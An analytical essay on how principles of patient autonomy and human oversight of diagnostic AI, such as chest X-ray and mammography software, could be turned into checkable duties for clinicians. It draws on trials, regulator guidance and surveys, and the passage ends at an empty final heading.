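# Turning autonomy and oversight into checkable duties for clinicians who use diagnostic AI

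## Diagnostic AI, the principles, and what makes a duty checkable

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, classify or suggest a disease from a patient's images, records or answers. Most of it works on images such as chest X-rays and mammograms. The World Health Organization (WHO), the European Union and national health departments have all issued codes or laws that apply to it, and two principles recur in them: patients keep their autonomy, and humans oversee the software. A principle here is a general value that doesn't specify which act it requires. It is hard to turn a principle into a duty, which specifies who must do what, and by when, so that someone else can check whether it was done.

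### Four ways of using the software

How much a clinician has left to oversee depends on where the hospital puts the software.

Diagnostic AI can act as a second reader. In British breast screening, two experts look at each mammogram. A trial called EDITH, which began recruiting in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women, tests whether software can replace one of them, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. In colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial at 12 hospitals in England where this raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) from 48.4% to 56.6%. In a Spanish screening programme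 they also describe, the software made no difference to how often advanced growths were found. For chest X-rays, Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine films found 209 undiagnosed lung malignancies, or about one in every 2,400 films.

X-rays wait hours or days for a report, and triage software moves the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this in a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, at five NHS trusts (the bodies that run England's public hospitals). They switched prioritisation on or off at random from day to day, over 93,326 X-rays. Reports came sooner with prioritisation, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47. But the median wait for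 a CT, the detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days either way, and the wait for a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance.

The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), a press release from June, calls chest X-ray software "proven" and promises it to every trust in England by 2029. Half already have it. The department cites "early data" that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. The LungIMPACT result is a good reason not to assume that faster analysis means faster diagnosis. The press release also describes the software as a "second pair of eyes", but hospitals can use the same kind of product to decide which scans are read first, so the description does not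 settle what the clinician's job is.

A filter goes further than triage because the software clears the scans it classes as normal and no human reads them. Clinicians are wary of this. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed radiology staff in Glasgow before and after their hospitals began using software to flag suspected lung cancer. Months after the software was introduced, one radiologist had yet to find any group of patients for whom it could replace human reporting. The LungIMPACT figures give a rough idea why. Of the 558 people in the trial found to have lung cancer, 55 had an X-ray that the software had classed as normal, and radiology reports had noted something abnormal on 22 of those. The software was there to order a queue, though, and a hospital that wanted a filter would presumably set it more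 cautiously. The closest practice in colonoscopy is for the doctor to remove a tiny polyp, judge its type by eye with the software's help and skip the laboratory test. Baydili and colleagues consider the evidence still too weak for routine use.

Conversational models also suggest diagnoses, based on a description of symptoms or a transcript of a consultation. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of WHO's guidance on the family of models that includes ChatGPT lists diagnosis and clinical care first among five broad uses in health. A clinic may acquire such a tool without deciding to. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) gives the example of an AI scribe, software that drafts the notes of a consultation. If the scribe adds recommended tests or treatments to the summary, it legally becomes a medical device. A software update can make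 that kind of change, and the clinician may never hear of it.

### What the official texts ask for

Patient autonomy is a patient's authority over decisions about their own body and care, which they can exercise only if they understand the choice. Human agency is the capacity of anyone who deals with an AI system, clinician or patient, to reach their own informed decision. Human oversight is the task of monitoring the system, judging its outputs, and stopping or reversing them when needed. An override occurs when a clinician departs from the system's output.

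WHO put autonomy first among the six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health because "people must remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (UN News, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*, 2021). In the full text, which the International Telecommunication Union reissued (ITU, 2022), WHO asks that humans keep "full control" of medical decisions, that oversight "always be meaningful", and that clinicians be able to override the system's decisions. WHO also wants informed consent to cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, and wants patients who withhold consent to keep their access to essential services. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* lists further WHO guidance from 2023 and 2025 and finds the protection of autonomy across all of it.

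In that passage, "autonomy" means both human control over machines and a patient's control over their own care. One can exist without the other: a radiologist who overrides the software at will has secured the first, but the patient may not know that any software was involved.

The European counterpart, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), was written by an expert group and lists "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements. AI systems should allow people to make informed decisions, and oversight can take the form of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". Roughly, that means a person who can step in on every decision, a person who watches the system run, or a person who decides whether and when to use it. In a radiology department these are three different jobs with very different workloads, and any of them counts as oversight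 under the guidelines. The same group published a checklist in 2020, but it is a self-assessment that developers and users of AI complete. The guidelines are not law, unlike the later EU AI Act, which has its own oversight provisions.

### A glance and a full reading

This example uses an invented hospital in England, with a workflow close to the real ones in Glasgow and in LungIMPACT. Family doctors send patients with a persistent cough there for a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and software marks it as suspicious for lung cancer or not in less than 30 seconds (the figure Steel and colleagues give for the Glasgow product). Suspicious X-rays go to the top of the queue. A radiologist then opens the X-ray with the software's output beside it and writes the report. If the report is suspicious, the patient is sent for a CT.

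A policy might say that "a clinician must oversee the AI". One radiologist looks at a chest X-ray for three seconds, sees no reason to disagree with the software's marking, and signs. Another examines the whole image, including the places where tumours are easily missed (behind the heart, under the collarbones), and writes down a finding before opening the software's output. Both have overseen the AI, and both leave the same record, a signed report.

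The worry that clinicians will only glance at the film has some basis. A Glasgow radiologist told Steel and colleagues that on a couple of occasions people had arranged a CT because of the software's report without spending enough time on the film themselves. The radiologist attributed this to a lack of confidence among those who see fewer chest X-rays. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. One interview in one city can't show how often this happens, and experiments are needed to measure how strong the tendency is among clinicians.

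There is still a lot of room for error. In LungIMPACT, the software's output and the radiology report differed on 30% of films. Expert reviewers went through 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended some action in just under 5,000, or 19%. (The trial's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750, which appears to include disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Among the people who had cancer, 53 had a film that the radiology report called normal and the software did not. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, against 38 days where both had found something. For 22 people, the software called the film normal and the report did not. A department would therefore fail some patients if it either always sided with the software or always ignored it. Patients' safety depends on how well the clinician examines the film, which the word "oversee" does not specify.

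### Principles, standards and rules

WHO defines an ethical principle as "a statement of a duty or a responsibility", but its own principles fit that definition only loosely. They address developers, users and regulators together, and "humans should remain in full control" doesn't specify a task for any of them. WHO's own guidance warns about diffusion of responsibility, in which no one acts on a problem because everyone shares it. Academic advice is often just as general. Jha, Durak and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Algorithm for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice*, recommend "well-defined roles for medical experts and AI systems", which is sensible but doesn't tell a radiologist what to do.

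Standards and rules are both more specific than principles. A standard, such as "take reasonable care", describes conduct in general terms and leaves a court or a panel of peers to decide afterwards whether someone met it. A rule, such as "record your finding before opening the AI's", fixes the content beforehand. If the two radiologists are held only to the standard, the three-second glance will probably come to light only after a missed cancer and a complaint, when expert witnesses argue over what a competent colleague would have done. Under the rule, a clerk with no medical training can check the timestamps on the hospital's computer to see whether each radiologist recorded a finding before opening the AI's.

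Rules that are easy to check have two weaknesses. If a rule requires radiologists to record their own reading before opening the software's output, one who glances at the scan for two seconds and types "normal" has complied fully. A rule will also sometimes bind people it should exempt, such as a doctor at night with a collapsing patient, who has every reason to look at the software's flag first. A standard can allow for that case even if nobody foresaw it. A duty therefore needs to be good as well as checkable.

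In practice, documents mix the two. The Australian guide tells clinicians that they must "always critically evaluate AI outputs". This is a standard, and hardly anyone could prove that they had met it or that a colleague had not. On the next page, the guide tells them to label records that AI helped to create, and anyone can open a record and look for the label.

### The parts of a checkable duty

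A checkable duty has seven parts: the person bound, the trigger, the act, the time limit, the exceptions, the evidence that shows compliance, and the consequence of a breach. Few real requirements have them all. England's lung cancer pathway comes fairly close. It requires that a patient with a suspicious chest X-ray have a CT within 72 hours, preferably on the same day, which gives a trigger, an act and a time limit. The scanner's records provide the evidence, and Woznitza and colleagues used them to show that hospitals mostly miss the target. Only 477 scans in the whole trial fell within the 72 hours. Of the roughly 1,000 that followed an X-ray coded for CT referral, at least three-quarters took four days or more.

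As Woznitza and colleagues describe it, the pathway does not specify who must meet its demand, so the family doctor, the radiologist and the booking office can each hold one of the others responsible. Woznitza and colleagues suspect a shortage of scanners and staff, which no individual clinician can fix, so naming a responsible person would not necessarily help the patient and might only determine who gets blamed.

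In the June press release, the UK's digital government minister, Ian Murray, was far less specific, promising to expand the technology "with clinicians firmly in control". A minister's quotation isn't drafted as law, but WHO's "full control" is no more specific, and a hospital could easily copy either phrase into its policy. The table compares Murray's phrase with a line about alerts from the Australian guide.

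| Part | "With clinicians firmly in control" | "Review alerts and notifications for action, then record your action" |
|---|---|---|
| Person bound | "Clinicians": the family doctor, the radiographer or the radiologist | The clinician who uses the tool |
| Trigger | None | An alert |
| Act | None; being in control is a state | Review the alert, record the response |
| Time limit | None | "In a timely manner" |
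| Exceptions | None | None |
| Evidence | None | The entry in the record |
| Consequence of breach | None | None of its own; existing professional and legal obligations apply |

The Australian line is much the better of the two, but it still fails in the X-ray hospital because it applies only after an alert. The 55 people with cancer whose films the software classed as normal would have set off no lung cancer alert, so nobody would have owed them anything under it. "Review" is also as weak as "oversee", because a three-second look would satisfy either. The guide's "timely" is unclear too, since for a flag that appears at ten to six on a Friday evening, just before the radiologist on duty changes, it might mean that night or Monday.

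There are three main views on how to fill these gaps: existing professional standards already do it well enough, clinicians need specific new duties, or the duties belong with hospitals and manufacturers. The choice among them depends on four disputed questions: whether clinicians catch the AI's errors, what patients should be told, what an inspector can measure, and who should write and enforce the rules.

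## The view that existing professional standards are enough

On this view, clinicians already owe their patients competence, accurate records, an informed choice and responsibility for what they decide, whatever equipment they use. Diagnostic AI therefore needs no new code of ethics, just as a new scanner doesn't. A radiologist who agrees with the software and signs after a three-second glance has already done something wrong, because the signature vouches for the report. If a competent colleague would have found the tumour, the radiologist has failed the patient in the same way as someone who hurried through films thirty years ago without such software.

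### What regulators tell clinicians

Several professional regulators (bodies with legal power to license and discipline clinicians) have built their positions on this view. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in its question-and-answer page *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that they "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies". They should discuss the technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the other options, work within the limits of their competence, keep up to date, and raise a concern if a system may put patients at risk. All of this advice is based on *Good medical practice*, the GMC's general code. *The development of Good medical practice* says the code "isn't a set of rules" and that doctors need their own judgement to apply it. The GMC adds that it "can't tell" doctors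 what to do in individual situations. But the GMC also expects those who create, test and update a product, including employers, to stay responsible for that work afterwards.

Ahpra, the agency that regulates health practitioners in Australia, gives more detailed guidance in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, which has a review date of August 2024. It says practitioners "must apply human judgment to any output of AI", even if the national devices regulator has approved the product. At a minimum, they should review the product information: how the developer trained and tested the tool, on which populations, what it is for, and where it should not be used. They should tell patients about the AI, but those who use software to help interpret images needn't explain how it works.

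Ahpra presents these as existing obligations. But reviewing the product information is a fairly specific act, and a hospital could record who had done it and when. A supporter of this view would answer that the duty of competence already required this review, and that Ahpra only spelled it out for a new tool. That seems fair, so the view is compatible with quite specific guidance, as long as a regulator derives it from duties that clinicians already have.

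Other bodies take a similar view. Pharmacy Business reports that the UK's pharmacy regulator tells pharmacists to keep meeting its standards when they use AI. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026, compares learning to use AI with clinicians' duties when any other innovation arrives, according to Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026). The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* is specific to AI and includes consent in some situations, but the doctor is still responsible for every clinical decision.

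Even a regulator that covers a single specialty can word its standards generally. In Australia, the Medical Radiation Practice Board's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* says that imaging staff must be able to "assert effective control over AI supported systems". A radiographer would learn no more from this about what to do in daily work than from the British minister's "firmly in control".

One part of the GMC's code comes close to a checkable duty: doctors must report adverse incidents with medical devices that put, or could have put, someone's safety at risk. The duty specifies who must act, what triggers it and what they must do, and the report is the evidence, but there is no time limit. In the 2024 edition, the GMC added "software, diagnostic tests, and digital tools" as examples of devices after doctors said that the guidance could be clearer. A general code can therefore be extended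 to a new technology with a few extra words. The duty's weak point is that doctors can only report software errors that they notice.

### The workshop of February 2026

At a day-long online workshop on 27 February 2026, regulators and patients debated whether AI calls for anything new. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England, commissioned the workshop. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 service users, 16 attendees from regulators, one from the registers of practitioners who are not regulated by law, and four others. The organisers asked them what should be in place for responsible use of AI, who should answer for harm, who should find faults before a product goes into use, and how far to favour learning over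 blame.

Smith and colleagues report that guidance should start by "helping registrants apply existing professional standards to AI". One attendee thought that existing expectations covered the matter. In the Professional Standards Authority's *Let's talk about artificial intelligence and professional regulation*, policy director Melanie Venables likewise says that regulators' standards already include transparency, consent and accountability. She sees it as an open question whether AI creates any ethical situations that are really new.

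The attendees saw little need for new ethical *principles*, but someone can agree with that and still want new duties. Some attendees also thought that professionals might need specific guidance to put the existing principles into practice.

The finding may also reflect who attended the workshop, since 16 of the 38 participants came from regulators and were, in effect, assessing their own organisations' standards. There was no panel of professionals who use AI, because the medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA) was consulting them separately. The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) reports that its roundtables involved more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and representatives. The Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026) reports that, a few weeks before the workshop, three professional bodies in imaging called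 for "clear and consistent regulation" of developers, healthcare providers and professionals. Their call didn't assess the existing codes, but it suggests they found the current arrangements unclear. In the finding's favour, Smith and Ives, who co-wrote the workshop report, hold in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors* (2026) that clinicians lack guidance on AI, so they had no obvious reason to overstate it.

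The attendees' best argument compared AI transcription with dictation. The organisers gave them an invented case in which an AI transcription tool wrongly records that a man called Kai has had suicidal thoughts. His social worker, short of time, skims the text for a couple of minutes and pastes it into the record, and Kai gets an urgent mental health assessment that he didn't need. One group saw no new problem here, because for decades professionals have dictated notes for others to type, and the person who dictated always had to check the typing and sign it off.

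This argument is convincing for a transcription tool, because the social worker was present at the conversation, remembers it and can check the text against it. In another of the workshop's cases, a radiographer called Lewis looks at a CT scan on which software has marked a tumour, and the tissue looks entirely clear to him. The software can't show why it marked the area, and it may be able to detect changes before a human eye can. Lewis has no original to check its output against. His position is closer to that of someone whose colleague has a good record but gives an opinion and refuses to discuss it. Medicine has ways of handling that, such as a second opinion or a team meeting, and a supporter of existing standards could point to them. But in the scenario, hospital policy allows staff to follow the software and the patient wants the drug, and a general duty of care doesn't settle whether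 to follow Lewis's reading or the software's.

Another attendee warned that guidance written for all AI "risks genericising it to the point it stops saying anything". This is a good argument against a new code covering all AI, but a weaker argument for relying on existing codes, which have to cover AI and everything else a clinician does. The attendee proposed discussing individual technologies and varying the approach with the risk, which would lead to more specific guidance.

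Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that a regulator might require professionals to confirm that a product is approved for the use in question, follow the guidance on its use, check its output for "face validity", and report errors. Anyone can look up an approval. Face validity means roughly that the output looks plausible, and the three-second glance would pass that test. So far the regulators have been less specific. The Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent on Supporting the safe, effective and ethical use* (2026) sets out plans by the PSA, the ten regulators and 28 registers for shared principles on AI. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*, quotes the phrase "high-level principles".

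### The argument from judgement

Some defenders of professional judgement have a deeper reason for distrusting lists. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, take it from Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher who held that medicine has its own morality, which comes from the encounter between a sick person and someone who has promised to help. In Pellegrino's account, a clinician has to answer three questions in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with the first two. The last takes practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what is right in a case that no general instruction quite fits. Suppose the software correctly marks a small tumour in a woman of 91 who has said for years that she wants no more hospitals. Her doctor still has to decide whether to send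 her for a CT.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore decline to start from a list of ethical principles, because they fear that someone will codify the list and build it into algorithms that may one day overrule the clinician's ethical judgement as well as the clinical one. They give no example of this happening. Their fear is also about ethics enforced by software, which differs from a written rule that a doctor can break for a good reason and explain afterwards.

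Defenders of existing standards think that when evidence shows a tool reduces error, a clinician who refuses to use it without justification fails in professional responsibility. The clinician must consult the tool but need not defer to it. This is probably the most attractive part of the view, because the existing duty of competence produces a sensible new obligation as the evidence changes, without anyone having to draft a new rule.

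But the radiologist who glanced for three seconds had the same duty to use judgement as everyone else. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that clinicians short of time may take the software's output without analysing it. They write of the EU AI Act's provision that overseers should stay aware of this tendency: "Awareness, however, is not protection." The same is true of a professional code that reminds doctors to think for themselves. Omeljančiuk and colleagues instead propose protecting the conditions under which clinicians can exercise judgement, and they list five requirements for doing so.

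A ban on forced automation is the easiest of the five to check. Under it, departing from the output should be as easy as accepting it. They describe reading software that moves on to the next film when the radiologist accepts a finding but demands a justification when the radiologist disagrees. An inspector could count the clicks needed to accept a finding and to reject it. But only the hospital or the manufacturer can comply, since a radiologist doesn't configure the software.

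Traceability and explainability are checkable in part. For image software, the clinician should at least know how well it performed in validation, how it is known to fail, and what sort of people were in its training data. An inspector can check that this information is documented and who has opened the document, but would need an exam to find out who understood it. The next requirement, transparency towards patients, means that patients should know when AI contributed to a reading and to what extent. A note in the record could show that someone told them, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues don't specify who should do so or when. In the invented X-ray hospital, the radiologist may never meet the patient, and the family doctor may not know that software was used.

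The remaining two requirements protect the clinician's authority. Primacy of clinical judgement means that the software's marking on a film doesn't determine the diagnosis by itself. An inspector can confirm that the software has an override button and that no policy forbids using it, but can't tell from a signed report whether the radiologist judged the film or just accepted the marking. The last requirement lets clinicians choose which of the hospital's tools to use, so a policy that made the software compulsory for every film would clearly breach it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a patient's right to consent should not extend to limiting this choice, which is hard to reconcile with the GMC's advice to discuss AI and the alternatives with patients.

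When a requirement conflicts with an institutional demand, they ask whether the clinician can still exercise moral agency, and if not, the demand must give way. A clerk could not apply that test. The parts of their scheme that an outsider could check mostly bind hospitals and manufacturers, while what they ask of the clinician personally remains a standard. They might well reply that practical wisdom can only be expressed as a standard.

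### Rules against standards

The general case for standards is much older than AI, and part of it is that rules go out of date. "Record your finding before opening the AI's" makes sense for software that marks X-rays, but makes very little sense for a chatbot that a doctor questions back and forth. The GMC describes its guidance as a high-level framework that will apply "both now and in the future". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reasons similarly. Maddock-Jones, in *FCA*, reports that the regulator plans no extra AI regulations and prefers its existing framework because the technology moves so fast.

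Broad guidance also goes out of date, though less visibly. The workshop's attendees wanted regular review of whatever the regulators write. A rule can have a review date too, and a hospital can presumably amend its own policy faster than a national regulator can amend a code.

Rules also handle unusual cases badly. Attendees pointed out that the same standard can be too specific for some professionals and too loose for others, and a rule would make this worse. If Lewis's hospital ruled that the human reading always prevails, he might dismiss a real tumour. If it ruled that the software prevails, a healthy patient might take a harmful drug. A standard lets the team weigh the two risks. However, this case was foreseeable, since the workshop's organisers invented it in advance. The hospital could make a rule about procedure, such as requiring a second reader within a day, and leave the decision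 to judgement.

Checkable duties can also lead to box-ticking, as when a radiologist types "normal" after two seconds, and inspectors who count only compliance will encourage it. But the hospital's computer records the time of each entry, so a head of department who finds four hundred two-second entries has reason to question the radiologist. Under existing professional standards, the head of department would see only the radiologist's signatures, which look like everyone else's.

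Legal theorists also point out that a good rule takes effort once, when it is drafted, while a standard takes effort each time someone applies it, because that person must work out afresh what reasonable care required. Rules therefore tend to suit situations that recur often, and standards tend to suit cases that are rare and varied. Reading chest X-rays with software is among the most repetitive tasks in medicine, so the case for leaving it to a standard is fairly weak, though the case for a standard is much stronger for the conversation with the 91-year-old woman.

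### What would defeat this view

A standard depends on someone judging conduct afterwards, so complaints help show how existing standards work in practice. The trade paper HSJ (2026) found that the GMC received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged misuse of AI, and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC opened investigations into two of the first eight and closed the other six at triage. The nursing regulator had received five referrals by early July 2026 and had opened a full investigation into one.

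These numbers are very small, and they fit two opposite explanations. Clinicians may be applying the old standards well, or hardly anyone may be in a position to complain. A patient whose cancer was missed sees a report that said "normal" and doesn't know that a program produced that result first. One workshop attendee wrote, "Users may not recognise that the AI is incorrect", and a clinician who doesn't recognise the error can't report it either. More complaints would not show which explanation is right.

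Two studies would help test this view. In one, researchers would show experienced radiologists the record of a three-second reading that missed a tumour and ask each of them separately whether it breached the professional code. If nearly all said yes, the code would already contain the duty. If they split evenly, it would be hard to argue that clinicians already know their duties.

The other would be a trial in which some departments worked under the existing standards alone and others also followed a specific rule, such as recording a finding before opening the software's output. Researchers would count how many of the software's errors each group caught. If the rule made no difference, regulators would have good reason to leave their codes as they are. If it led to clearly fewer missed cancers, the view would fail, even if every doctor who missed one under the old standards had plainly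 breached them, because blaming the doctor afterwards does little to help the patient.

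## The view that clinicians need specific new duties

Supporters of new duties think that a clinician can know the professional code by heart and still not know what it requires when software suggests the diagnosis. Smith, Downer and Ives (2023), in *Clinicians and AI use*, make the fullest case for this. They call on the UK's regulators to write guidance for clinicians whose software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment. (Smith and Ives later co-wrote the report of the February 2026 workshop, whose attendees preferred to start from existing standards.)

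### Neither a tool nor a colleague

Doctors could always consult a textbook or ask a colleague, but they still had to weigh up the answers and propose a plan themselves. Supporters of new duties argue that software can now do that work too, leaving the doctor to accept or reject its proposal.

According to Smith and colleagues, regulators wrote their rules on technology for passive tools that behave in fixed and predictable ways, and their rules on working with others for human colleagues, whom a doctor must treat with respect and stop if they endanger patients. Software that recommends a diagnosis fits neither set of rules. The regulators' codes therefore don't settle whether a clinician is responsible for the software's mistakes, what to tell a patient about a recommendation that nobody can explain, or when to override a recommendation. Smith and colleagues consider borrowing the rules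 for smart ventilators, which adjust their own settings while a clinician watches almost constantly, but watching is of little use when diagnostic software is meant to detect things the clinician can't.

A 2022 report from two NHS bodies told clinicians to fall back on general principles of good practice, which Smith and colleagues compare to "asking them to make it up as they go along". Clinicians and hospitals interpret these principles differently, so two patients with the same film may get different care. Smith and colleagues consider this unjust to patients and unfair to clinicians, who could put their registration at risk by guessing wrong. They propose a single document for all the clinical professions, published before the software arrives.

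In the first step of this argument, Smith and colleagues specifically have in mind software with "evolving functionality", which changes its behaviour while in use. A product that stays the same until its manufacturer updates it is much more like an ordinary tool, but it can also become unpredictable. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI had not changed, but it began to recommend recalling three times as many women as before, nearly half of everyone screened, until the site recalibrated it. A scalpel doesn't do this, so the point about tools also applies to AI products that don't change while in use.

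The step about unequal care is weaker. Radiologists disagreed about films long before they had AI, and Smith and colleagues offer no data showing that AI makes them disagree more. If every radiologist relied on the same product, their reports might become more alike. The injustice is clearer when the difference in care comes from hospital policy, such as when one hospital lets staff overrule the software and another forbids it.

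Some evidence supports the claim about fairness to clinicians. In a January 2026 position paper, the Royal College of Radiologists reported that its members were uneasy about their legal liability and had limited trust in the tools' accuracy. New duties might not reassure them, because clinicians could be blamed for failing to meet any specific duty.

### Loose enough and tight enough

Smith and colleagues propose five contents for the guidance:

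- what clinicians and the software's creators owe each other when they work together
- the knowledge and skills that a clinician needs to use the system safely
- rules to make sure that the system is safe, and that someone has dealt with problems such as biased data
- standards for reporting problems
- thresholds at which a clinician can or should decline to use the system and rely on their own knowledge

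They also suggest that clinicians and creators could share responsibility for harm, perhaps through joint insurance. A professional regulator could recommend this, but it has no power over a software company.

The thresholds are the most distinctive proposal, and an invented case from the Royal College of Radiologists shows why they matter. A busy hospital uses software to move abnormal head scans up the queue, but the product is not approved for children. A child arrives with a bleed in the brain. The radiographer notices it on the scan but tells nobody, assuming that the software will flag it, and the scan waits for several hours. With a threshold such as "do not rely on this software for anyone under 16", the radiographer would have known to report the bleed by phone.

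Smith and colleagues want guidance that is "loose enough" to cover any system that may arrive and "restrictive enough" to define misconduct. It is hard to see at first how one sentence could do both. "Use AI with care" covers every system but is so vague that almost nobody could be found guilty of breaking it. A rule about one version of one product would be easy to enforce, but it would soon be useless.

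A general rule can meet both demands if it refers to a document specific to each product. For example, "do not use software on a patient whom its instructions exclude, unless you record the reason" applies to any approved product, and anyone can compare the patient's age with the instructions. But the rule depends on clear instructions. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a study that found suitability for children unclear for 41% of devices. A general chatbot may have no instructions for diagnosis.

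A disagreement like the one between the radiographer Lewis and the software is harder to handle, because the scan is clearly within the product's intended use. No manual can settle in advance who is right, and a rule requiring a second reader would suit only some kinds of software. So both demands can probably be met when deciding which patients a product is for, but probably not when deciding when to disagree with it.

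### The PEG-AI survey

*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a pilot survey on what such guidance should contain. The survey ran for a month from 14 May 2024, and 42 people answered, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals. Respondents could rate each of six themes, such as preventing harm and protecting patients' autonomy, and each of 15 draft items of guidance as "essential", "important", "somewhat important" or "not important", or choose "don't know".

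Support for the safety duties was close to unanimous. Of the 42 respondents, 39 rated it essential to prevent harm, 38 to withdraw a system suspected of causing harm that can't be mitigated, and 34 to use AI only within one's own competence. Support was lowest for requiring professionals to obtain informed consent before using AI. Twenty-six respondents rated this essential or important, and five rated it not important, more than for any other item. Twenty-seven rated patients' right to reject AI as essential or important, and 32 gave one of those ratings to patients knowing that AI is in use.

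The comments were more divided than the scores. Thirty-seven people rated it essential or important for professionals to keep their own role and to justify accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendations, but some respondents asked what the AI was for if the professional still made every decision. Thirty-six wanted professionals to use AI only for its designed purpose, but one respondent pointed out that doctors already prescribe drugs for other purposes, such as diabetes drugs for weight loss.

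Smith and Ives recruited through social media and existing networks, and they don't claim that their respondents represent anyone else. Of the 42 respondents, 18 were disabled and 30 were women. Twenty-six (62%) favoured consent, but even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent with support of about 47% to 75% in the population. The survey therefore can't show whether most people want a consent rule. It is better evidence of which objections a rule would meet, because an objection can be good even if only one respondent raises it.

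Respondents could also give every item a high score, because they rated each one separately and never had to choose between them. Nearly everyone can agree that "adequate" records are important without agreeing on what to record. Smith and Ives drew the items from existing guidance, including WHO's, and most are still closer to principles than to duties.

After the pilot, Smith and Ives added items on training, on keeping up the skills to work without AI, and on drift, which is a change in the software's performance as patients, scanners or settings change. Professionals would have to allow for drift when deciding whether to use AI for each patient. But the respondent they quote on this point said that professionals "will not have the tools or expertise" to judge whether the performance was still safe. In an illustration from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between the software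 and humans over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. An auditor would notice this rise, but a radiologist looking at one patient's film could not. The drift item therefore looks like a mistake as a duty on individual clinicians.

In their slides *Professional Ethical Guidance for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives plan a second survey and then rounds of consultation to see whether most people can agree on the guidance.

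### When a doctor may, must or must not rely on the software

A threshold for declining to use software also raises the question of when doctors must use it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, answers this using English negligence law. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 added that this opinion must stand up to logic.

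Berz denies that ignoring diagnostic software is negligent just because the software finds more tumours than the average radiologist. Beating the average doesn't show that the software is better than a particular radiologist or better for a particular patient. Software can also improve overall results while doing worse for groups that were rare in its training data.

In Berz's framework, a doctor may use a product that has regulatory approval if the patient has given informed consent and clinical judgement supports its use. A doctor must not use an unapproved product, or use an approved one beyond its intended scope or on a patient it doesn't suit. Blindly relying on an output that contradicts the clinical signs could also be negligent.

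The doctor has a duty to use the product only if two more conditions are met. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, must have endorsed it. The doctor must also have information about what the product is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly. If so, the doctor should normally use the product, and *must* explain any decision not to. Good explanations are that the product was unavailable, that it wasn't designed for that patient, or that the patient refused it, but "mere unease" is not enough.

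Endorsement matters because approval mainly covers safety and technical compliance, whereas NICE assesses whether a product works for patients and is worth the money. A radiologist couldn't repeat that assessment for every product. English courts already expect doctors who depart from established protocols to explain why. Transparency matters because NICE endorses a product for patients in general, and only the doctor can notice that a particular patient is an exception.

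Berz adds that doctors can have a duty to follow a particular output only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the software produced it. A calculation in the article shows how easily doctors can misread an output. Suppose 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and a test catches 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, the test flags 9 who have cancer and about 89 who don't, so a flagged woman has roughly a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor who follows the test but tells her the chance is 90% has misunderstood the result.

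Still, the condition seems too strong. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that drugs must meet clear standards of evidence and AI products don't yet. This is a good reason to demand better trials. But if NICE had endorsed a product based on such trials, it is unclear why the doctor would also need a heat map of the X-ray. Berz concedes that these aids can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

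Berz's discussion of missing records gives a better argument for specific duties. In one case, an employer had not taken legally required noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In another, the court drew no inference from a doctor's side not producing a call log, because there was no duty to keep one. A rule that radiologists record their own reading before opening the software's output could therefore allow a court to count a missing reading against the defendant, even if no inspector ever checked for it.

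### Guidance that has become specific

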